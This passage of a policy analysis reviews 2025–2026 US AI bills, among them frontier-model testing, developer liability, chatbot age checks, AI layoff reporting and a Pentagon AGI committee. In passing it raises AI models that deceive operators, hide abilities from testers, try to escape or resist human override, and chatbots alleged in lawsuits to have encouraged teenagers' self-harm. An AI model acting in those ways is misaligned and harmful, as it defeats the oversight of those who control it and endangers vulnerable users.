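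The waivers could cover almost any federal regulation or guidance document, but not statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue. A lender, for example, has to tell rejected applicants why it refused them credit, which is hard if the decision came from a model that nobody fully understands. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked OSTP to have this requirement relaxed. Under Cruz's bill, a lender could get a waiver from the regulation, but not from the basic duty, because Congress also wrote that into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

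Cruz said that the sandbox was "NOT a free pass" and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". That is true of statutes, but the government could not enforce the waived regulations against a company that kept to its agreement.

The SANDBOX Act would have had little direct effect on frontier safety, since there were no federal testing rules to waive. It also couldn't have waived the duties in S. 2938, which would be statutory, though it might have allowed waivers of regulations the Energy Department wrote to carry them out. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency would weigh a product's benefits against deceptive practices, physical damage to consumers' property, and risks "likely to cause" injury, death or serious harm to health. A 1% chance of causing mass deaths would probably not count as such a risk, because the deaths are unlikely, yet most concern about catastrophic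 risk is about cases like this.

### The White House wanted tests that companies could refuse

Cruz took the idea of a sandbox partly from the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, although he had called for one earlier, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The plan came from an order Trump signed three days into his term, and FedScoop described it as prioritizing innovation and the removal of barriers over guardrails and safety.

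The White House plan also endorsed testing, though that was not its emphasis. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and for government research on how to interpret and control AI systems. It acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. The administration and the sponsors of S. 2938 therefore agreed that the government should test the most capable models. They disagreed about whether companies could refuse, and the sponsors wanted the tests to cover a wider range of dangers.

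David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was more hostile to the reasons for testing. In August he argued that "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because the leading companies' models were clustering at similar levels of ability and no single system had improved itself and left the rest behind. In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks accused the company of scaring people to win regulation that would hurt startups.

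The first argument is a reasonable reply to people who expected one company to take over the world in a sudden leap, but a weak reply to people worried about misuse or loss of control, since several equally capable models give several chances for something to go wrong. The second may have been fair criticism of some state proposals, but it fits S. 2938 poorly because few startups could afford to cross the bill's compute threshold and Anthropic does not appear to have endorsed it. Sacks did not mention the bill in either argument. Axios reported a similarly general White House warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

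### Opponents of the bill, and opponents of bills like it

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan as a White House adviser before returning to think-tank work in August, was the most prominent critic to attack S. 2938 by name. Samuel Hammond, his colleague at the market-oriented Foundation for American Innovation, held quite different views. Twelve days before the bill was introduced, Hammond had asked Congress to have the government monitor frontier models in real time. The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill, arguing that it would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools". Coyle called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme".

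The trade associations' positions on mandatory testing are harder to determine. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of statements in support of Cruz's framework and his SANDBOX Act, includes statements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, along with Meta, Microsoft and Dell. None of them mentioned S. 2938, which had not yet been introduced. Some were more reserved than the committee's heading suggested. Microsoft thanked Cruz for his leadership and looked forward to working on the bill, and the Business Software Alliance said that sandboxes "can be valuable tools". A company could support the SANDBOX Act and still accept federal testing of frontier models, because the bills deal with different rules.

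Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, objected to the "new regulatory roadblocks" in Kelly's plan, though her main complaint was about its taxes.

*The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, presented Cruz's proposals as pro-innovation. The institute's researcher Adam Thierer told a House subcommittee on 18 September that Congress had to act promptly on a national framework (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The hearing's title contrasted a nationwide strategy with "Californication". Many people in this group saw state law as the urgent problem in the autumn of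 2025 and thought a two-senator bill with no preemption clause deserved little of their time.

AI companies and investors also put money into elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It planned to back candidates who favored light national regulation and oppose those who favored stricter rules. Meta set up its own political committees for state elections. In November, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for the House. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill imposing safety duties on the largest developers.

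That month, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced a rival group called Public First, which hoped to raise $50 million. Neither side was campaigning over S. 2938, and neither of its sponsors was up for election in 2026, since Hawley's term runs until January 2031 and Blumenthal's until January 2029. But every House seat and about a third of Senate seats would be on the ballot that year, and members considering whether to join Hawley and Blumenthal could see what had happened to Bores.

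### The race with China

Critics said that federal tests would slow the US in its competition with China. They could point to Europe, where reviews already delay some products. Kraus cited a 2025 survey in which 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said that government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American ones. A trade association commissioned the survey, and businesses may misjudge why their products are late, but it is believable that such delays are more common in Europe. Delays also harm people who need the products, such as patients whose tumors doctors could have found sooner with a model's help.

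Supporters of testing replied that S. 2938 covers only the largest models, and that a hold on release would not stop a company from using a model internally or training the next one. Kraus also argued that some rules make a country more competitive, such as the location tracking that the Chip Security Act would require. He doubted that regulation explains Europe's lack of technology giants, because most of the big European rules came after American companies had become dominant.

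Given these replies, the bill would probably slow the race much less than critics feared, but a long delay is still possible because the bill sets no deadline for testing. A 90-day limit like the one in Romney's bill would have answered most of this objection. Critics who think even 90 days is too long would then have to explain why such a small lead over China justifies releasing a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

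### Model weights in government hands

Giving model weights to the government could also help China. Chinese spies would have a second place to steal the best American models from, and companies could not control how well a federal agency guarded its copy.

One reply is that testers can find serious problems without the weights. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another trick, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. CAISI's work with the company was voluntary. But such tests reveal much less about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

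It would be better for government testers to work on the weights inside the developer's own secure facility. The bill would let the department demand the weights but would not require their removal from the facility, so the Secretary could arrange tests this way. Congress could also have required this in a sentence or two.

### The Energy Department or CAISI

In 2025 CAISI was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and had recently tested their products. Giving the testing job to the Energy Department risked duplicating that work. Biometric Update also expected both industry and civil liberties advocates to question placing what it called "pre-market approvals" in an energy agency. The department has little experience with damage to civil liberties or labor markets, two of the harms the bill lists.

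For the most dangerous tests, though, the Energy Department looks like the stronger choice. It has classified laboratories and staff with security clearances, and its nuclear security agency had been testing since 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear weapons. CAISI was a small office inside an agency facing staff cuts. It also relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and they might be more guarded if it could fine them.

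The two bodies could divide the work, with the Energy Department handling weapons and CAISI handling deception and ordinary security flaws. But involving CAISI would not have made the bill much more acceptable to Cruz. At the May hearing he called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, and CAISI's parent agency exists largely to develop standards.

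### A threshold that gets out of date

A fixed threshold misses capable models such as R1, and over time it can also cover too many others. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train ordinary models above the threshold, and the department would end up demanding materials for products far behind the frontier.

Biometric Update defended compute as relatively easy to observe, which makes it a good first filter for deciding whom to test. But that doesn't justify making the compute threshold so hard to change. Congress could have let the Secretary adjust it within limits, or add models that scored above a certain level on standard tests. Either change would have given an agency more discretion, which opponents of licensing feared most.

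### From testing to licensing

Many critics expected the program to become a licensing system. Coyle noted that nothing in the bill forbids the department to regulate, but a federal agency needs authority from Congress to impose duties, and a bill does not grant a power merely by not forbidding it. A few months later, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* went further, claiming that the department could nationalize a company's technology if it did badly in tests. That is wrong, because the department could only prepare options for Congress.

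The objection is much stronger as a prediction about politics, because the critics were largely right about what the sponsors and their allies wanted next. MIRI's author hoped that the department's recommendations would start "an iterative process of government oversight", and valued the bill partly as a precedent for imposing costs on developers. Under the bill, the Secretary must also propose licensing requirements within a year.

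Whether that counts against the bill depends on what the tests find. If they show that frontier models are harmless, a licensing bill will be harder to pass than it would be now, because opponents will be able to cite the government's own data. Licensing may be a good idea if the tests show that models deceive their operators and try to escape. Opponents who are confident that the danger is exaggerated ought to be less afraid of the results, though they can reasonably worry that an agency will exaggerate the danger if its future depends on finding it.

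### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model. Releasing weights helps researchers and small companies, and the Action Plan encouraged it. The bill treats publishing weights as deployment, so a developer would have to comply with the bill before publishing them. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, defended openness while arguing against a separate bill on AI companies' liability. He said AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, exists because researchers could "release and iterate on imperfect models in the open".

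S. 2938 would not have covered AlphaFold. Training its best-known version took an estimated 3 × 10^21 operations, about 1/30,000 of the bill's threshold. For much larger models, open release of the weights is also a reason to test earlier, because a company can quickly fix a fault in its own chatbot but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

The bill threatens open development mainly because its duties might extend to a university group that retrained a very large open model. An exemption for modifications that use little additional computation would have protected most such groups, but it would also have exempted someone who removed a model's safeguards with little computation.

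### Why the bill got no hearing

Congressional records show that the Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee. This was a little surprising because the bill's program would be in the Energy Department, which normally answers to a different committee. The referral gave control of the bill to the Commerce chairman, Ted Cruz, who wanted to remove AI rules. Kraus calculated that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills in that Congress had gone to Cruz's committee, compared with 16% for the next busiest. Roll Call wrote that Cruz might have the best chance of passing his own agenda, because he was chairman and large technology companies would probably support it.

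Neither of the bill's sponsors sat on the committee, also. A copy of the U.S. Congress listing from 8 December still showed Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and no action since introduction. The chairman might have scheduled at least a hearing if several of his own members had pressed for one. But a lack of cosponsors can't explain everything, since Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act alone, and it had not become law by February 2026 either.

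Cruz's bill would allow OSTP's deregulatory resolutions to be discharged from a committee after ten legislative days, but S. 2938 had no such procedure. Hawley could have held a hearing on frontier testing in a subcommittee he chaired, as he did in September on chatbots and children, but only the Commerce Committee could mark up the bill unless the full Senate removed it from that committee.

Cruz does not appear to have said publicly why he took no action on S. 2938, so the idea that he blocked it is conjecture based on his general opposition to such rules and his power over the agenda. He may have just ignored it, and a year later he was calling AI "scary stuff" and hoping to make progress on a bill about catastrophic risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The government shutdown, which began two days after the bill was introduced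 and lasted until 12 November, also left less time for new business. Industry spending may have made other senators cautious about supporting the bill, but there is no public evidence that it changed any senator's decision.

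## Autumn 2025 bills on liability, children and jobs from the same senators

While S. 2938 waited in Ted Cruz's committee, Hawley was working with Democrats on three bills about AI harms that were already visible. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the developers of AI products that injure them. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from companion chatbots, and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make employers report layoffs due to AI. Only the GUARD Act is known to have left committee, by a vote of 22 to 0 in April 2026. The other two made little more progress than S. 2938, so members seem to have responded to harm to children in particular rather than to present harms in general.

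### Parents before Hawley's subcommittee

Thirteen days before introducing S. 2938, Hawley chaired *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Lima-Strong called it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety. Three parents testified, along with Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

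Megan Garcia, who had opposed the state moratorium in June, lost her 14-year-old son Sewell to suicide in 2024. He had spent months attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters. "The goal was never safety," she said of the company (CADE, *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*). Matthew Raine's son Adam died at 16. His family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death (O'Brien, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*, 2025). A mother who testified as Jane Doe said that Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and up when her son downloaded it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025).

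No court had yet ruled on these accounts from the families. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI replied that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025).

Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded internal communications about chatbot policies from those three companies and from Google and Snap (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The AI LEAD Act followed on 29 September and the GUARD Act on 28 October. The next day, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It settled several lawsuits in January 2026, including one from Sewell's family. By September, there had been at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around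 the country* (2026).

All five witnesses told the senators that chatbots needed some form of required safety testing, according to IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. None of the bills would fully meet that request. The GUARD Act doesn't require any testing. S. 2938 requires it only for the largest models and mostly for other dangers, so it probably wouldn't cover a small company's companion chatbot. California came closer in 2026 with a law requiring independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

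### The AI LEAD Act: suing the developer

Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 2937 with Hawley on the same day as S. 2938. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites the deaths of teenagers to argue that AI companies prioritize getting to market over safety.

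The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers much more than chatbots. It defines an AI system as almost any software that uses computation to help make predictions or decisions. It sets no compute threshold, and even an ordinary payroll program might qualify.

A developer would have to compensate people for harm it caused in any of four ways:

- It failed to take reasonable care over the design. The injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide and refers the user to a crisis line.
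- It failed to take reasonable care over warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- It made an express promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
- It sold or distributed a product in a defective, unreasonably dangerous condition. This is strict liability, which means that the developer has to pay however careful it was.

Under the bill, harm includes death, injury, property damage, financial loss and emotional distress. Developers normally need not warn people about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. A business that uses someone else's AI product would be liable mainly if it substantially altered or intentionally misused the product. It could also be held liable for the developer's part if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

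The bill would let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue in federal court. It doesn't list companies, which is odd because its findings mention harm to businesses. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital might have to rely on an attorney general or on state law.

The bill would set a federal minimum, overriding state law only where the two conflict and letting states adopt stronger protections. This is almost the opposite of the moratorium that the Senate struck out in July. The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this might be unfair to developers, which is a reasonable worry because a company can't redesign a product it has already sold.

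The trial lawyers' association and a firm that represents victims of social media endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Both would gain work from it. Democrat Peter Welch of Vermont and independent Angus King of Maine became cosponsors in March 2026. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, also listed Marsha Blackburn in May but not in August, so the bill had three or four cosponsors. As of June, BillTrack50 still listed the referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action, and the bill does not appear to have moved by December. Durbin retires in January 2027, so someone else would have to lead a new version.

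### The GUARD Act: chatbots and minors

Hawley introduced S. 3062 with Blumenthal and four other senators: Republican Katie Britt of Alabama and Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), would have required every user of nearly any chatbot to open an account and prove their age. Adults would have had to show identification or pass an equally reliable check even to get help with a spreadsheet.

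The Judiciary Committee narrowed this considerably before approving it on 30 April 2026. In the committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), the age checks apply only to AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user. They would work like this:

1. On the day the law takes effect, the company freezes every existing companion account.
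2. The user proves that they are an adult, with a government ID or with age information that a bank, app store or device maker has already verified. Typing in a date of birth is not enough.
3. The company shuts out anyone who turns out to be a minor, and rechecks its other users periodically.

All consumer chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and they could not pose as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. The committee removed a requirement to repeat the disclosure every 30 minutes.

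The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offense, compared with $100,000 in the original version. One is knowingly or recklessly offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that push minors toward suicide, self-harm or violence. The original version would also have punished designing or developing a chatbot that merely posed a risk of soliciting minors for sexual conduct.

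The definition of a companion is still the hardest part. A chatbot can meet it by simulating emotional interaction and having exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user", so a general assistant that comforts an unhappy teenager could qualify. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, supported the penalties but wanted a definition that separates companions from the assistants most teenagers use for schoolwork. NPR found the opposite problem in some new state laws, which the industry helped to draft and which exempt most of the popular chatbots.

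ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also objected to the ban itself in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), arguing that parents should decide because a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differ in maturity. It also criticized the bill for leaving equally protective state laws in place and so doing nothing about the patchwork of state rules.

The bill lost no votes in committee over these objections. Cruz, who also sits on Judiciary, voted yes, though he had introduced a rival bill that week and wanted revisions, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also voted yes, despite doubts about the security of the data that age checks would collect. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. Any senator would have found it hard to vote no in front of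 them, so the committee was probably less content with the text than the 22 votes suggest.

By then the bill had 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion on the day of the markup. The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on 11 May and was still there on 4 August, according to Hinduja. It does not appear to have had a floor vote by December 2026.

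### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act: counting layoffs

Hawley and Warner introduced S. 3108, a bill to collect data on AI's effect on jobs, on 5 November 2025. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley said that experts projected AI would raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in May that unemployment could reach that range. Some economists expected much less disruption, and collecting data is a sensible response to that disagreement.

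The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would count the people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and the jobs they had left empty, for reasons "substantially due" to AI. The department would publish the figures a month later. It would also decide which private companies had to report.

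The employer would decide whether AI was the reason, and the bill includes no penalty for getting it wrong or for not reporting. A company could blame a reorganization to avoid bad press, or impress investors by crediting AI with cuts it would have made anyway. The count would also miss jobs that were never created. If an accounting firm doubles its business without hiring any trainees, it has no layoffs or unfilled positions to report.

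The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* still listed it there in September 2026, and it does not appear to have advanced by December.

### Could these laws reach a catastrophe?

When a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself, as when a system escapes control, a company has trained a model without being able to make it behave reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If the model was large enough, an exchange in which it encouraged self-harm would meet S. 2938's very broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario. But the company could still correct the chatbot or turn it off, which nobody could do in the cases that worried Beall and Tokuda.

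Of these bills, only the AI LEAD Act could apply to extreme harms. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not defend itself simply by saying it did not intend its model to act that way. The bill would also complement S. 2938, because a company that released a model after a bad test report would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

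The threat of lawsuits gives an AI company's owners too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, however, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. The Transportation Department values preventing one death at about $13 million. By that measure, some 38,000 deaths would cost $500 billion, OpenAI's value in October 2025, and its owners would lose nothing more if the disaster were ten times larger. Courts could also make a company pay only after the harm had happened, and a victim might be unable to prove which company's model had helped to design a virus.

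The bill is also poorly suited to a model that escapes before release. Both strict liability and the usual test for a defective design depend on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and a model still inside the laboratory hasn't been sold.

The GUARD Act offers much less. The committee added a clause forbidding the Attorney General to write rules on the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI beyond the bill's own requirements, and removed a power to issue subpoenas. So the senators who approved the bill took care to prevent its use as a general AI law. The jobs bill is only modestly connected to S. 2938, whose testers could use employers' reports to help judge damage to labor markets.

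### A coalition or a distraction

These bills might have helped efforts to address catastrophic AI risk by getting senators from both parties used to regulating AI companies. IAPP saw growing common ground between child safety advocates and AI safety groups that autumn. But the bills might instead have hurt those efforts by giving members of Congress an AI problem with visible victims to work on, rather than a danger that many found speculative.

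| Bill | Could it reach a catastrophe? | Cosponsors in December 2025 | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Yes, through testing, but with no power to block a release | 1 | In the Commerce Committee at the end of 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Partly, through lawsuits after the harm | 1 | In the Judiciary Committee |
| GUARD Act | No | 11 | Approved 22–0, then on the Senate calendar |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | No | 1 at introduction | In the labor committee |

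The GUARD Act is the exception among the four, probably because it would burden a few kinds of chatbot, while the AI LEAD Act would expose most of the software industry to lawsuits, something Republicans have long been reluctant to do. A friendly committee and the deaths of teenagers can't fully explain the difference, because the AI LEAD Act went to the same committee and its sponsors also cited such deaths.

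By 10 December the GUARD Act had gained Republican cosponsors Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Mike Lee of Utah and James Lankford of Oklahoma, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. But as of 8 December, Blumenthal was the only one of the act's 11 cosponsors who had also cosponsored S. 2938. This is weak evidence that the GUARD Act was not building a coalition on catastrophic risk, because S. 2938 had had only ten weeks to attract cosponsors. Maggie Hassan, who cosponsored the GUARD Act, and King, who cosponsored the AI LEAD Act, had both cosponsored Romney's bill in 2024, so their interest in catastrophic risk predated the 2025 bills.

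The argument that the bills were a distraction is also weak. The GUARD Act took up the Judiciary Committee's time, not that of Cruz's committee, where S. 2938 would probably have stayed even without any chatbot bills. Chatbot bills did multiply, and by the summer of 2026 other pairs of senators were introducing their own. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes one from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

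The best evidence of a distraction is Hawley's statement at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to hold companies responsible "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But his examples that day were AI agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, and within about a week he and Murphy, one of the GUARD Act's first cosponsors, had announced a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack into computers.

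## December 2025: what became law and what did not

In 2025 Congress passed one provision that mentions AGI by name. Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up a committee of its senior officials to plan for AGI and other AI more capable than any that exists today. The section places no duty on the companies building such systems. Republican leaders tried and failed to use the same law to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump then signed an executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and lost funding but cannot overturn their AI laws.

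### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The House passed the NDAA by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 20 a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Trump signed it on 18 December. The votes don't indicate what members thought about AGI, because section 1535 is a tiny part of a law that also authorized about $900 billion in defense spending.

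The provision gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officer of each military service, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can also add people from defense "innovation centers", so a few outsiders might take part.

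The committee must do six things:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast how frontier models, AI agents, new chip designs and other technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess what America's adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
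- study how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect military commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, measurable goals and an estimate of the money and people needed;
- analyze the threat from hostile uses of advanced AI and prepare defenses.

The strategy comes closest to dealing with loss of control. It must include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and an assessment of whether people can override an AI system. But an override only helps if operators realize in time that they need it and the system doesn't interfere with it. S. 2938 would have had the government test for those problems. Section 1535 mentions neither deception nor resistance to shutdown. The committee could cover both in its policy on risks, but it could also comply with the law by writing a report mostly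 about drones and the chain of command.

The Deputy Secretary must report the findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. In this one respect, section 1535 is more open than S. 2938, which would not have required the government to publish anything. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

### How the text changed

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who helped write the 2024 Senate roadmap, had introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense* (2025) lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican ones. The bill's text, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), specifies the same chairs, nearly the same members and the same three dates as section 1535. Much of the wording is also identical, so the two almost certainly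 come from the same draft.

It is harder to say who made the changes. Leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees negotiated a compromise NDAA from the versions each chamber had passed, without a formal conference, and comparing Rounds's bill with the final law shows only the result.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AGI Steering Committee | AI Futures Steering Committee |
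| Policy on evaluation and risk | None | The first duty listed |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For "risk-informed" adoption and oversight of advanced AI |
| Human override | Not mentioned | Part of the strategy |
| Funding ideas | Loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | Only a general estimate of resources |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None |
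| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The final law dropped AGI from the title but addresses risk more than Rounds's bill did, which makes it the better version for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. Rounds's bill mostly treated AGI as something for the department to acquire before its rivals did. It called for "ethical and policy guardrails" but did not specify what they should prevent.

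Dropping the definition was probably a mistake, because the department can now choose a demanding one and report that no system is close to meeting it. Lawfare pointed out that the law leaves AGI undefined, and described it as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. A system that could do most office work but kept failing at one kind of puzzle would meet Lawfare's definition but not IBM's.

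The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems is also awkward, because every system exists once it is built. The phrase is most sensibly read as referring to systems more advanced than those available when the law passed, in which case the policy would already apply to models released in 2026.

### No duty on developers

If a company finds that its newest model hides its abilities from testers, Section 1535 does not require the company to tell the Defense Department. The committee cannot demand the model's weights, order a test, delay a release or fine anyone. If the company never sells to the military, the committee may know only what is public about the model.

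The committee could still affect developers indirectly, because the department is a large customer. If its new policy required certain evaluations before it bought a model, companies that wanted the contract would have to accept them. But that would depend on the department's choices, and the requirement would not apply to models that a company sold only to the public or kept for its own research.

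This limited scope helps explain why groups with different priorities liked the provision. ARI, which had backed both Romney's bill and S. 2938, counted it among five wins in the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, also listed it in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. ARI could see it as preparation for dangerous AI and AFPI as preparation to compete with China, and the text supports both readings.

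### Did the committee meet its first deadline?

By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public evidence that the department had formed the committee or that the committee had met, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation. The report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027.

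Basumallik and colleagues thought the committee could force a distracted bureaucracy to plan for AGI, but also described how it could fail. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own. Its members have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon and may hand the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements between the services. Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report was due.

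In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. The topics he suggested were about competition with China.

Hegseth's views may matter more than the committee's membership. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, three weeks after the law passed, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who work for him would find it hard to recommend slowing adoption because a system might not be reliably under control.

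### The rest of the defense law

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the NDAA. Many of them are meant to help the military adopt AI faster.

Section 1533 gives a team of Pentagon technology officials until June 2027 to create a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is not used solely for research or testing. The assessments could therefore miss an extremely capable model that a small classified team is testing, which is arguably the system that most needs checking.

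Section 1513 is the part of the law most likely to change how AI companies behave. It requires the department to write security standards against risks such as insider threats and tampering, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Better security makes it harder for a foreign government or a criminal to steal a dangerous model. The department must weigh that benefit against how much the standards would slow AI down, and companies can avoid the standards by not taking the contracts.

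MeriTalk reported that negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan measure that would have made American chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling abroad. The negotiators did include restrictions on American investment in advanced Chinese technology. So industry could keep a measure it disliked out of the final text even on China policy, where the parties largely agreed.

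### The second attempt to block state AI laws

In mid-November, less than five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the first moratorium, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to preempt state AI laws. In a social media post on 18 November, Trump called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and urged Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass it separately.

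The case for a single standard is stronger than the July vote might suggest. A company that sells the same model in every state can face conflicting definitions and reporting deadlines, and a large developer can afford the lawyers much more easily than a small one. But Congress still had not passed a federal safety law to replace the state laws, the objection Jack Clark had raised in June.

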